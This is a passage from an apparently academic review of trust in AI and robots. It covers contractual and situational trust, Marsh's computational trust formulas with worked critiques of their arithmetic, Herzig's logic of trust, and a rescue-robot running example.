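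But the fact that people trust machines does not show that they ought to. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, and his title separates that claim from the question of whether they should. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying trust to AI at all, and treats the appeal to people's existing attitudes as one of the arguments to be answered. A defender of a functional account can reply that good trust is trust that leads to good decisions. That standard is enough for the leader to decide whether to send the robot, but not to decide whom to hold responsible afterwards.

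### Trust that a contract will hold

Together with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the idea of trust in a commitment. They argue that all human trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, such as classifying medical samples correctly or not discriminating by race. The contract may start out as an unspoken expectation, but they want developers and researchers to state it. Their main definitions are:

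- A system is trustworthy to a contract *C* if it is capable of maintaining *C*.
- A person trusts the system to keep *C* if she perceives it as trustworthy to *C* and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, she does not trust it.
- Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

Researchers can apply the last definition by measuring a person's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring her trust again. If the leader trusts the robot only because its control screen looks polished, fitting a weaker gripper will not change how much she trusts it. Her trust is then unwarranted even if the original gripper was excellent. The Georgia Tech volunteers followed their guide robot regardless of how badly it had performed. If they followed it because they trusted it, little of that trust seems to have been warranted by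 this test.

Contractual trust is also possible in a system that performs poorly overall. Suppose a credit-scoring system is right for 90 per cent of one group of applicants and 10 per cent of another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is only 50 per cent, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can depend on it for the first group. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They treat each contract as conditional on context, which makes contractual trust a form of situational trust.

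They drop the idea that the machine itself intends to keep its word. They write that an AI system has no real intent and that its capabilities reflect the developer's intent. Yet they use "trust" only when the user attributes intent to the automation, and otherwise call it reliance. Oddly, this means that a leader who thinks the robot is trying to reach the casualty trusts it, while an engineer who thinks it is running a program merely relies on it, even if both expect the same performance and have the same amount to lose. A formal model can drop the requirement that the user attribute intent without losing any of the useful definitions.

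Jacovi and Miller leave out trust in the developer, which they classify as trust between people by proxy. But they want the word "contract" to imply that the developer has an obligation, so their model excludes the party that can betray the user's trust.

Contractual trust need not be appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person's belief that a contract will hold may be unrelated to the system's trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller's separate notion of warranted trust addresses this, but establishing that trust is warranted requires an experiment, and they acknowledge that methods for running one are underdeveloped.

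Another problem is that contracts are easiest to write for foreseen situations, while Lee and See argue that trust matters most where no procedure applies. A contract such as "Bring the casualty out safely" covers most of what might happen in a rescue, but nobody can test it until someone decides what "safely" means.

### What people mean when they say they trust a machine

Jian and colleagues investigated whether people understand trust differently when a machine is involved. According to Abbass and colleagues, the study had three phases. The researchers first ran an experiment with three conditions to collect words related to trust and distrust, then used a questionnaire to measure how similar the words were in meaning, and finally asked participants to rate pairs of words. They found that people's perceptions of trust did not differ between relationships with people and with machines,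 and that trust and distrust were opposites.

This evidence is about how people use the words, so it does not refute Baier, who said that everyday talk of trust blurs two attitudes together. It does support using similar words in questionnaires about people and machines. The finding that trust and distrust are opposites also allows both to be measured on a single scale. But Hawley distinguishes a third state, in which someone neither trusts nor distrusts. On a single scale, a leader who has seen the robot succeed and fail equally often may get the same middle score as a leader who has never heard of it.

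Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust separates performance trust from moral trust. It scores how reliable and how capable a trustee seems for the first, and how sincere and how ethical for the second. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* reports that people tend to care more about performance when the trustee is a machine, while trust between people usually involves both. This is compatible with Jian and colleagues' findings, since people may understand the word "trust" the same way and still look for different qualities in a robot and a colleague.

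The same paper describes a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians. Another system might strike less reliably because its safeguards make it hold back. The first would score higher on performance and the second on ethics. A high ethics score would show that people approve of how the machine behaves, but it would not show that the machine has moral motives.

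Behaviour can reveal differences that questionnaires miss. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system. They treated this partner either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those who treated their partner as a teammate sent more chat messages about the task, and sent them equally often to people and machines. But participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance and information only to people. Calling a machine a teammate changed how people worked with it, but they still did not treat it entirely as a person.

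Some studies of trust may not measure it. Jacovi and Miller argue that to trust a system, a person must depend on it and have something to lose, so asking whether she trusts it with a trivial task shows very little. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a collection used to test whether language systems can explain their answers. Only two or three had tasks that take a person at least a few minutes of reading and have an undesirable outcome if the answer is wrong.

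### Treating the machine like a working dog

Nathan Wood's "humans as handlers" proposal, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, is that people who work with opaque autonomous systems in areas such as warfare should begin by thinking of themselves as handlers, as if the system were a trained dog. People trust such dogs, which are neither persons nor simple tools. A handler cannot see the dog's reasoning and knows that it may disobey, but learns from long experience when it is likely to make a mistake.

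Wood wants teaming to begin before the system is finished, whereas most discussions assume that operators receive a finished one. Handlers would take part in the system's training, try to trick or break it, and stay involved in repairs after it has been used. Under this arrangement, a handler who decides to "take off the leash" is responsible for what follows, and must refuse to deploy the system if the risk to civilians is too great. Handlers should view the system as a collaborator whether or not it is really an agent.

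Wood recognises several limits to the analogy:

- One faulty AI system may control many vehicles at once, while a frightened dog is a single dog.
- Bad data or electronic attack can cause failures unlike anything a dog handler has learned to recognise.
- Armies want machines they can afford to lose, but attachment can get in the way. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.
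- Dogs can show sincerity, and it is unclear how an AI system could.

Wood argues for the proposal but offers no experiment showing that handlers make better decisions than ordinary operators. Familiarity could make people trust a system more without making them better at predicting it, and Wood concedes that pet owners who know their animals well do not always predict their behaviour. Software adds to the problem because an update can change how a system behaves after a handler has spent a year learning it. Jacovi and Miller quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who says that he becomes tentative about many of his word processor's functions after every upgrade. A formal model should therefore record which version of the machine the evidence comes from.

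It also seems unfair to hold the handler solely responsible. She can answer for sending a system into conditions she knew were unsuitable, but hardly for a fault its manufacturer concealed.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity in a machine

Mayer and colleagues identified three qualities in a trustee, and ability is the easiest of them to apply to a machine. It can mean the probability that a particular version of a robot completes a given task under given conditions. People can estimate that probability from trials without attributing motives to the robot.

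For a machine, integrity can mean staying within stated limits, such as never moving a casualty whose neck is unsupported, even when breaking the limit would finish the job sooner. Trusting a machine to do this is contractual trust. Integrity in this sense resembles ability at a further task, obeying the limit, so it needs a task subscript that it lacked in the model for people. It is still worth keeping separate from ability at the main task, because the targeting system that ignores civilians would score high on that ability and low on integrity.

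Benevolence is harder, since it depends on why the trustee acts. Abbass and colleagues describe it more loosely, as how well the trustee's actions match the trustor's goals and motivations, and a modeller can give that a meaning. Suppose the robot chooses between routes by giving weight *w* to the casualty's interests and 1 − *w* to its owner's. The direct route is worth 10 to the casualty but does 4 points of damage to the robot, and the slow route is worth 6 and does no damage. The robot takes the direct route if

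10*w* − 4(1 − *w*) ≥ 6*w*

which is true when *w* is at least 0.5. If the leader sees it take the direct route, and knows that it chooses in this way, she learns something about whose interests it serves. But the robot does not care about the casualty. Its designers chose *w*, and they may have done so because considerate robots sell better.

Benevolence in the full sense and the part of integrity that concerns honesty therefore have to describe the people behind the machine. A model can include the manufacturer as a second trustee, with its own scores for benevolence and honesty. The leader's trust in the robot to carry a casualty would then depend on her evidence about that robot at that task and on her opinion of the manufacturer. If she learns that the manufacturer hid a fault in one robot, she should have less trust in all its other robots, including those that have never failed.

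## How do general trust and trust in a situation fit together?

A leader who judges her robot separately on every job, in every context, soon needs more estimates than she has evidence for. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Marsh proposed that an artificial agent could keep one general level of trust in each partner and use it to calculate its trust in a particular situation. He later simplified the method in a textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*. The two versions sometimes lead to opposite decisions, and both have flaws that are easy to miss without working through numerical examples.

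### Three kinds of trust on one scale

Let *x* be the trustor, *y* the trustee and α the situation. Marsh writes basic trust as *T*ₓ, general trust as *T*ₓ(*y*) and situational trust as *T*ₓ(*y*, α). Basic trust reflects all of *x*'s experience so far and, like Rotter's generalised expectancy, does not refer to any particular trustee.

Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. He uses α to represent the action and its context together. Each α is specific to one agent, because two people in the same room may know different things about what is going on.

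Each kind of trust has a value from −1 up to, but not including, +1, and negative values mean distrust. Marsh excludes +1 because it would be blind trust. He thinks someone who trusts blindly has stopped considering the trustee, and so is not really trusting. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is close to what Marsh excludes, so the two disagree about whether the firmest trust counts as trust. Marsh keeps −1 for complete distrust because people usually reach it by careful thought, though he doubts it is wise to use it, since there may always be someone even less trustworthy.

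A trust value of zero means neither trust nor distrust. An agent may have zero trust in a stranger, in a partner it feels indifferent about, or in one whose good and bad behaviour have cancelled out. One more observation should change its view of the stranger a lot and its view of a familiar partner very little, but the trust value is the same for both. *And so, to Calculations* leaves it to the agent's designer to decide what zero means. The designer could avoid the ambiguity by storing the number of observations with the trust value.

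Marsh also suggests how to convert from a scale of 0 to 1, with values below 0.5 becoming distrust and values above it becoming trust. If we stretch the scale evenly, the rescue leader's average trust of 0.80 in her robot becomes 0.60, and her trust of 0.55 in it to carry a casualty through smoke becomes 0.10.

### The rule for situational trust

Marsh calculates situational trust by multiplying three numbers:

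*T*ₓ(*y*, α) = *U*ₓ(α) × *I*ₓ(α) × *T̂*ₓ(*y*)

*U* is utility, or what *x* stands to gain. *I* is importance, or how much it matters to *x* that the thing gets done. The hat on the last term marks it as an estimate of general trust. Utility and importance can differ a lot. Measured in money, $10,000 has the same utility for everyone, but it is far more important to someone with an empty bank account than to a billionaire.

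Suppose the leader wants the robot to clear a blocked doorway. Her estimated general trust is 0.6, the utility is 0.8 and the importance is 0.5. Her situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

That seems low for a robot she trusts fairly well. The reason is that Marsh's rule multiplies general trust by utility and importance, which are at most 1. An agent with positive general trust in a partner can therefore never trust it more in a particular situation than in general. But people often do, as when the leader trusted her robot more to map a corridor in clear air than she trusted it on average. Marsh's rule cannot reproduce that if the average is her general trust.

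The rule also has no term for how good the trustee is at the job, since utility and importance both describe what the job is worth to the trustor. Suppose Marsh has a general trust of 0.9 in his brother. A lift to the airport might have a utility of 0.3 and an importance of 0.5, which makes situational trust about 0.14. If the pilots collapse and somebody has to land the plane, utility and importance are both close to 1, and his situational trust in his brother as a pilot rises to about 0.9. Marsh includes a separate term for competence in the threshold so that he would not rely on his brother to land the plane.

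Situational trust in this model therefore roughly measures how attractive it is to rely on the trustee, and is not an estimate of what the trustee will do. This makes it hard to calibrate, because the leader's "trust" changes when she stands to gain more or less, even if neither the robot nor her evidence about it has changed.

### Optimists, realists and pessimists

An agent estimates general trust from the trust values it remembers. Marsh describes three ways to do this, which he associates with different dispositions. A realist takes the mean, an optimist takes the highest value and a pessimist takes the lowest.

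Suppose the leader remembers three values for the robot, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the last from the day it dropped a beam. With the utility and importance of the doorway, the three dispositions give these results:

| Disposition | Estimated general trust | Situational trust |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The optimist judges a partner by its best remembered experience and so ignores the dropped beam, while the pessimist considers only the dropped beam. Trust therefore depends on a single memory in both cases. Marsh himself points out that if the agent can remember only its last ten encounters, an optimist's trust may fall sharply when one very good experience is forgotten, even though the partner has done nothing wrong.

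An agent must also decide which memories to include. In his thesis, Marsh prefers to average over situations similar to the present one. This step brings the trustee's record at a particular kind of job into the calculation, so the estimate of "general" trust is already partly situational. For example, if the leader averages only over the robot's jobs in smoke, she gets an estimate specific to smoke instead of a single estimate that she uses for every job.

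Another problem with the textbook formula for the mean is that it averages past values of situational trust, which utility and importance have already reduced. The thesis averages past values of general trust instead. Suppose the leader starts with an estimate of 0.6, gets a situational trust of 0.24 for the doorway and stores that. If she uses it as her estimate for an identical doorway the next day, her situational trust falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.24, or about 0.10, which is less than half its earlier value even though the robot did its job perfectly. The explanation in *And so, to Calculations* describes averaging the results of past experiences, which would avoid this, so it is a better guide for a programmer than the formula.

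An agent has no record of a stranger, so it uses its basic trust as the estimate of general trust unless it has other information, such as a referral from a friend. A leader with a basic trust of 0.4 begins with a general trust of 0.4 in every new robot.

### The cooperation threshold

The agent then needs to know how much trust is enough. Marsh calls this level the cooperation threshold, and an agent cooperates if its situational trust is above it. In the textbook version,

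threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Suppose the leader rates the robot's competence at clearing doorways at 0.9. If she puts the risk at 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.17. Her situational trust of 0.24 exceeds this, so she sends the robot. If the ceiling has started to crack and she puts the risk at 0.6, the threshold doubles to about 0.33. Her situational trust is still 0.24, so she keeps the robot back.

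The thesis version has one more term. Marsh adds estimated general trust to competence:

threshold = (perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + *T̂*ₓ(*y*))) × importance

An earlier version of his formula, from 1992, had no such term. He added it because he thought competence was too shallow a notion without trust, and because cooperation should be less likely when trust is very low. The extra term makes the threshold much lower for a partner the agent already trusts:

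| Risk | Situational trust | Textbook threshold | Thesis threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.17 (send) | 0.10 (send) |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.33 (do not send) | 0.20 (send) |

The versions also give different results for the main worked example in the thesis, in which two agents each have a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone, and one considers asking the other for help. With a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and an estimated general trust of 0.63, its situational trust is 0.252. It estimates the risk of damage at 0.4 and the other's competence at 0.7. Its situational trust exceeds the thesis threshold of about 0.15, so it asks for help. With the textbook version, the threshold would be about 0.29 and the agent would not ask.

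There are good reasons to prefer the textbook version, which leaves general trust out of the threshold. In the thesis version, general trust raises situational trust and lowers the threshold, so it counts twice. Mayer and colleagues avoided a similar double count by leaving the trustor's opinion of the trustee out of perceived risk. The thesis version also fails badly when trust is negative. Suppose the leader's general trust in a robot is −0.5 and she rates its competence at 0.4. These add up to −0.1, so with a risk of 0.6 and an importance of 0.5, the threshold is −3. Her situational trust is −0.2, which is above the threshold, so she sends the robot. If she rated its competence at 0.5, she would have to divide by zero. Marsh lists these cases in the thesis, calls some of the results nonsensical, and says he may take general trust back out of the threshold.

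In the thesis, general trust can also stand in for missing evidence about competence. If the agent knows a partner but has never seen it do this kind of job, Marsh averages the partner's competence at other jobs and multiplies the result by general trust. A leader who has seen the robot perform at 0.9 elsewhere would rate its competence at clearing doorways at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The textbook threshold would then be about 0.28 even at the lower risk, and she would not send the robot. This caution is sensible, but whether trust earned in one task should carry over to another is an empirical question.

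Sometimes an agent has to do a task even though its trust is below its threshold. In a second furniture example, situational trust is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.243, but both agents have strict orders. Marsh suggests that the size of the gap can help the agent choose a "safety net", such as moving each piece a little at a time or having one agent watch the other's progress throughout.

### Importance cancels out

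Importance appears in both situational trust and the threshold, and it multiplies each of them. The agent cooperates if

*U* × *I* × *T̂* > (*R* ÷ *C*) × *I*

where *R* is risk and *C* is competence. As long as importance is above zero, we can divide both sides by it and multiply both by competence, which leaves

*U* × *T̂* × *C* > *R*

For the doorway, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432. The leader should send the robot whenever the risk is below 0.432, whether clearing the doorway is a minor convenience or the only way to reach a survivor. Doubling the importance from 0.5 to 1 doubles both her situational trust, to 0.48, and the threshold. Importance cancels out in the thesis version too.

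*And so, to Calculations* reduces any threshold above 1 to 1. This cap does not restore the effect of importance on the decision if the inputs to situational trust stay within their ranges. Situational trust is then always below 1, so the agent refuses with or without the cap. Importance would affect the decision only if situational trust could also go above 1.

When importance is zero, situational trust and the cooperation threshold are both zero. Marsh writes that the agent will then always cooperate, and leaves the problem for future work. But his rule requires situational trust to be greater than the threshold, so the agent should never cooperate in this case.

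Marsh considered two views of how importance should affect trust. An agent should demand more trust if a job is too important to do badly, or accept less if it is too important to leave undone. He meant his usual threshold to express the first view. For the second, he offers a formula that divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so that importance no longer cancels and the threshold falls as the job becomes more important. However, he notices that this formula gives higher thresholds than the usual one for the same importance. For the doorway at a risk of 0.3, switching to this formula raises the thesis threshold from 0.10 to 0.40, so a leader in a hurry keeps the robot back.

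Importance does affect the decision when the trustee is a stranger, because Marsh's thesis estimates a stranger's competence as basic trust multiplied by importance. A robot the leader has never met therefore seems more competent when the job matters more. Suppose her basic trust is 0.6, the utility is 0.8 and the risk is 0.4. She would refuse the stranger's help with a job of importance 0.2 and accept it with a job of importance 0.9. Marsh's reason is that people should expect a more competent agent to do a more important job, but the leader's need for a competent robot is not evidence that this one is competent.

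*And so, to Calculations* suggests a later extension that works better, which is to subtract from the threshold the regret the agent expects to feel if it does not go ahead. In the riskier doorway case, if the leader's expected regret is 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.23. This is just below her situational trust of 0.24, so she sends the robot. With the same regret but an importance of 0.9, her situational trust would be 0.43 and the threshold 0.50, so she would not send it. Importance now affects the decision in the direction of Marsh's first view. In practice, though, the leader's regret would probably grow with the importance of the job. If it grew in exact proportion, importance would cancel out again.

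### Trust below zero

When the leader distrusts a robot, the rule for situational trust makes her trust it less the more utility she stands to gain. If her estimated general trust is −0.5 and the importance is 0.5, a utility of 0.4 gives a situational trust of −0.10 and a utility of 0.8 gives −0.20. This does not change any decision in the textbook version, because the threshold there is never negative and she would refuse either way. It would matter if she had to choose the least bad job for a robot she distrusts, since she would pick the least useful one.

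If utility and general trust are both negative, their product is positive, so the agent has positive situational trust in a partner it generally distrusts, for a task it does not want done. Marsh calls this behaviour Machiavellian, but also an unexpected bonus, because we could read the positive value as trust that the partner will not carry out the task. But that reading changes what the number means halfway along the scale, and under the decision rule the agent would still go ahead. The textbook version avoids the problem by assuming that utility is positive.

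A harder problem is that no amount of need can justify relying on a trustee whose trust value is below zero. If we convert from probabilities as before, zero means an even chance of success. A leader whose only way to get a casualty out is a robot with a 45 per cent chance of success therefore has a trust of −0.1 and must refuse to use it. The simple rule based on gains and losses would let her send the robot if success were worth enough. *And so, to Calculations* similarly asks whether Marsh would let his brother fly the plane if everyone else on board were incapacitated. Most people would, because the alternative is a certain crash. Neither version of the threshold has a separate term for what happens if the agent does nothing, so the person estimating risk would have to include it in the estimate.

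In the thesis, Marsh concludes that he should perhaps have first decided how trusting agents ought to behave, then chosen the range of values and the operations. He chose multiplication because it is simple, and many of the problems above follow from that choice.

### What happened when Marsh simulated trusting agents

Marsh tested the thesis version in computer simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In his standard version, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0.

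In one experiment, an agent that began with very little trust in its partner (0.08) repeatedly met an agent that began with a lot (0.86). Marsh wanted to know whether the trusting agent could teach the other one to cooperate by taking the risk of cooperating first. How long this took depended almost entirely on how the suspicious agent used its memory:

| How the suspicious agent estimated trust | Rounds before it cooperated |
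|---|---|
| Mean of everything it remembered | More than 170 |
| Mean, with a memory of ten encounters | 127 |
| Mean, with a memory of one encounter | 22 |
| Highest value it remembered | 13 |

Because memory was unlimited, the low starting value kept lowering the mean. After 112 rounds, the suspicious agent had scored 555 points and the trusting agent had scored none, yet the trusting agent was still not close to defecting. Marsh compares this behavior to pathological trust in people.

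This is partly because the program did not keep the numbers within their proper range. The trusting agent began with a situational trust of 3.71, on a scale that should stay below 1, and its threshold was only 0.054. Marsh says that the program's crude calculation of utility sometimes produced artificially high values. The results also conflict with the thesis's rule that an agent's general trust falls by 10 per cent each time it cooperates and its partner defects. After 112 such rounds, the trusting agent's general trust should have been almost zero, but Marsh reports 0.59. The order of the results in the table is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

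The simulations also revealed a fault in how agents learned. Agents raised or lowered trust by a percentage of its current value, so trust could approach zero but never cross it. If an agent had a trust of −0.10 and its partner then behaved perfectly, its trust would move to −0.09 and then to about −0.08, but it would never stop distrusting that partner. An agent that started at exactly zero would stay there. Marsh says he noticed the problem only after running the program. In a later experiment, he changed general trust by a fixed 0.05 each time, so an agent at −0.10 would have positive trust after three good experiences.

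The textbook chapter suggests changing trust by a tenth of the importance of the situation. For a job of importance 0.5, the leader would need about twenty successes to go from zero to nearly full trust. According to *And so, to Calculations*, Jonker and colleagues (2004) found much faster changes, with people reaching full trust after two good experiences and distrust after two or three bad ones. The chapter also offers a version in which trust is slow to build and quick to lose. A good experience adds a tenth of the importance, and a bad one subtracts ten times the importance. The chapter describes this loss as ten times faster than the gain, but the loss is actually a hundred times faster. A single failure at a job of importance 0.5 would subtract 5 from trust, on a scale that is 2 wide.

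Marsh also put 21 agents on a grid and had them play whenever they met. When all the agents moved at random, those that chose at random whether to cooperate or defect took four of the top five places. When trusting agents could move towards partners they trusted, they formed stable groups. In one run the highest scorer was a realist that never defected, and after Marsh scattered the agents by hand, most of the leading agents gathered around it again. In another run, low-scoring agents adopted the strategies of high-scoring ones every 25 moves, and the number of random agents fell from six to one.

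Marsh's experiments show that agents can run the formulas and that the results sometimes look like trust, but they are weaker evidence that the formulas help. Marsh reports typical runs instead of averages over many, and agents that met more partners tended to score higher regardless of how they behaved. The random agents also moved at random, so the trusting agents may have won because they could choose their partners, and a much simpler rule would have let them do that too. When movement was random and the opponents played tit for tat, copying their partner's last move, the winner was a "trusting" agent that defected every time.

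### Disposition, situation and experience

Researchers on automation divide trust slightly differently. Abbass and colleagues describe a later proposal by Marsh and Dibben, who distinguish dispositional, situational and learned trust, and a model with the same three layers that Hoff and Bashir built from a review of experiments. In Hoff and Bashir's model, a person's trust before she uses a system depends on her disposition, her situation and what she has already learned, for example from using similar systems. Her disposition varies with culture, age, gender and personality, and her situation includes both her surroundings and her own state. Once she starts using the system, its performance and design features affect her learned trust.

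Dispositional trust is close to Marsh's basic trust, and learned trust is close to his general trust. But "situational trust" means different things in the two schemes. For Marsh, it is the result of the calculation, the trust that *x* has in *y* for α, whereas in the layered models it is one of the influences on that result. For example, an exhausted rescue leader may trust the same robot less for the same job, which is a situational effect in the layered models. Marsh's formula has no obvious place for her exhaustion, unless it changes her estimate of one of the formula's terms.

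The layered models are better for listing what an experimenter should measure or hold constant. They do not specify how to combine the layers, so a machine cannot use them to decide what to do. Marsh's model produces a decision, but it relies on strong assumptions about how the parts combine.

One of these assumptions is that basic trust matters only at the start. Once an agent has a record, *T*ₓ drops out of the calculation. The experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues support part of this, because people's early trust in an automated aid fell once they had worked with it. Abbass and colleagues add that the early trust led to misuse when the aid was worse than a person's own judgement. An initial disposition therefore seems to give way to experience, as Marsh's model predicts, but it may not disappear. In the workplace studies that Colquitt and colleagues combined, propensity to trust still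 had a small effect when people also had information about the trustee. Marsh's model can allow for this if we treat optimism and pessimism as part of a person's disposition, because they affect how she reads the record for as long as she keeps it.

After gaining experience with an aid, participants in Dzindolet's experiments used it too little, even when it performed better than they did. An agent that averaged an accurate record would not make this mistake, but a pessimist who remembered the aid's worst error would. People may also have judged the aid correctly and overestimated themselves. Feedback comparing their performance with the aid's ended the disuse, and it would help under either explanation.

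Marsh's formulas have no term for comparing the robot with the leader doing the task herself. If her trust in the robot is 0.6, she makes the same decision whether she would clear the doorway better than the robot or cause the ceiling to collapse on her.

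## What does it add to name the action and the context?

Marsh's formulas use one symbol for an action and its context together. If the leader has little trust in the robot to carry a casualty through smoke, the symbol does not show whether the low trust is due to the task of carrying a casualty or to the smoke. Other authors give the action and the context separate places in the trust relation, and some add a place for the trustor's goal. They disagree about how many places the relation needs.

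### From two places to four

The shortest statement of trust, "*x* trusts *y*", names only the trustor and the trustee, as in "the leader trusts the robot". The political scientist Russell Hardin wrote that trust generally has three parts, in which *x* trusts *y* to do *a*. Naming the action lets us say that the leader trusts the robot to map a corridor but not to carry a casualty. Kearns adds the context, so that *x* trusts *y* to do *a* in context *c*.

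Kearns gives something a place in the trust relation if changing it alone can make the difference between trusting and not trusting. He used to lend his car to an English friend who had got his American licence in a suburb. Then the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburb, but not in the city. The trustor, the trustee and the action are the same in the suburb and the city, so the three-place relation cannot represent the difference.

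He also points out that a relation between three things either holds or doesn't hold for any given three. If Kearns trusts his friend to drive the car only when it isn't raining, we can't say simply whether trust holds between Kearns, the friend and driving the car, so the relation must be missing a term.

Carr's *Trust* keeps the three-place form and divides it into pairs: the trustor trusts the trustee, the trustor values the action, and the trustee carries out the action. Carr notes that trust isn't necessarily transitive. The leader may trust her robot while the robot accepts maps from a drone that she doesn't trust. She then has a reason to ask which of the robot's jobs depend on those maps.

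Kearns uses "context" to mean something narrower than the conditions in the corridor. He thinks the trustor is the final authority on whether she trusts, so the context includes only what affects her own attitude. That includes facts about her, such as a prejudice she is unaware of, and her beliefs about the trustee, the action and the trustee's record at that action in other contexts. Suppose smoke fills the corridor and nobody tells the leader. Her context in Kearns's sense is unchanged, and so is her trust, but the robot's chance of getting through has fallen. A model of calibration therefore has to record both the actual conditions and the trustor's beliefs about them.

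Kearns allows a machine to be the trustee. He imagines waiting at a junction opposite a Tesla with its right indicator on and its windscreen tinted, so he cannot tell whether a person or the Autopilot is driving. He would pull out in either case, and finds it odd to say that he trusts the person but merely relies on the Autopilot. But he allows only people to be trustors, because he thinks a purely rational calculation leaves out part of what trust is. That would exclude a robot that estimates whether its operator is too tired to steer. The four-place form does not require this restriction, and models of artificial trust drop it.

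### Why the trustor's goal matters

Kearns argues that trust requires more than the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes. He imagines a servant who is certain that his master, a warlike despot, will invade a neighbouring country, and who has been frightened out of ever questioning it. The servant has the unquestioning attitude, but he dreads the invasion, and it seems wrong to say that he trusts the despot to invade. Kearns therefore adds a second condition, that the trustor must be counting on the action as a means to one of her own ends.

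The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone had already made the goal part of the relation. Their full version has five parts: the trustor, the trustee, the context, the task and the trustor's goal. Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, turns a four-place version without the context into formal logic. He writes Trust(*i*, *j*, *act*, *φ*), which he reads as "*i* trusts *j* to perform *act* in order to achieve *φ*". It is true when four things hold:

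- *φ* is one of *i*'s goals.
- In *i*'s opinion, *φ* will come about if *j* carries out *act* successfully.
- *i* thinks *j* has the ability to do *act*.
- *i* also thinks *j* is willing to do it.

Ability is the trustee's competence. Herzig uses "dependence" to mean the belief that the action would fulfil the goal. This is weaker than everyday dependence, because the leader may believe that the robot's map would meet her goal even when she could draw an equally good one herself.

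One sentence in the paper reverses the roles. It describes *act* as an action of *i* and *φ* as a goal of *j*, which would mean that the leader's trust in the robot depends on her own action and the robot's goal. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Herzig's reading of the formula and his formal definition both assign the action to the trustee and the goal to the trustor. A programmer who followed the sentence would check the leader's ability instead of the robot's.

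Naming the goal distinguishes cases that naming the action alone does not. Suppose the robot can clear a gap 60 centimetres wide. The leader can trust it to clear the rubble if her goal is to crawl through and look for survivors, but not if her goal is to bring out a stretcher. Her beliefs about the robot's ability and willingness are the same in both cases.

In Herzig's logic, an action consists of some things to change and some things to leave alone. Carrying a casualty might change "the casualty is inside" and leave "the neck brace is on" as it was. The robot is able to do this if it controls all these things, and willing if it attempts every change and leaves the rest alone. Its action fulfils the leader's goal only if the goal is achieved no matter what anyone else attempts.

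That last requirement is too strict for a team. Suppose the leader wants the casualty outside and the fire door still open, and a colleague is standing next to the door. The colleague could shut it, so the robot's action does not guarantee the goal. By the definition, the leader does not trust the robot to achieve the goal, even if she is sure her colleague will leave the door alone. A more practical definition would count only the actions she thinks other people might actually take.

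Herzig also distinguishes mistrust, which he describes as having no information about the trustee, from distrust, which is a belief that the trustee is untrustworthy. His formulas do not quite match these descriptions. The formula for mistrust holds when *i* has the goal and does not believe that *j* would achieve it, so it also holds for a leader who knows that the robot's gripper is broken. The formula for distrust holds only when she believes that the robot could do the job but is unwilling, and whenever it holds, the formula for mistrust does too. The beliefs are also all or nothing, so there are no degrees of trust to compare with a threshold.

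*The Metaphysics of Trust* argues that the basic form of trust is a different four-place relation, "*A*, by doing one thing, trusts *B* to do another". The leader who trusts the robot to bring the casualty out might do so by waiting in the street or by walking behind it under a cracked ceiling. The robot's job and the conditions are the same, but she has more to lose in the second case. In the simple model of gains and losses, if the gain is 1 and following the robot raises the possible loss from 3 to 9, her threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Whether her trust meets the threshold can therefore depend on what she does herself.

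### The trusted action set

A leader who has to give an order needs to know which jobs she can leave to the robot here and now. Let *A*(*y*, *c*) be the action set of trustee *y* in context *c*, let *T*ₓ(*y*, *a*, *c*) be the trust of *x* in *y* to do *a* in *c*, and let *θ*ₓ(*a*, *c*) be the threshold for that action in that context. The trusted action set is

*S*ₓ(*y*, *c*) = {*a* in *A*(*y*, *c*) : *T*ₓ(*y*, *a*, *c*) ≥ *θ*ₓ(*a*, *c*)}

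The set contains every action available to the trustee for which trust is at least as high as the threshold. The term and notation are this reference's own. The goal has no symbol, but it determines what counts as success and how much a success or failure is worth, so it affects both trust and the threshold.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for mapping a corridor, 0.7 for clearing rubble and 0.9 for carrying a casualty, in any air. The leader has two robots, and these are her (invented) trust values:

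| | Map (0.5) | Clear (0.7) | Carry (0.9) | Trusted action set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, clear air | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | map, clear, carry |
| Robot A, smoke | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | map |
| Robot B, clear air | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | map |
| Robot B, smoke | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | map |

Both robots average 0.65. If the leader knew only this average, she would let both robots map and do nothing else. That would be right for Robot B, but it would underuse Robot A in clear air, where she can trust it with everything.

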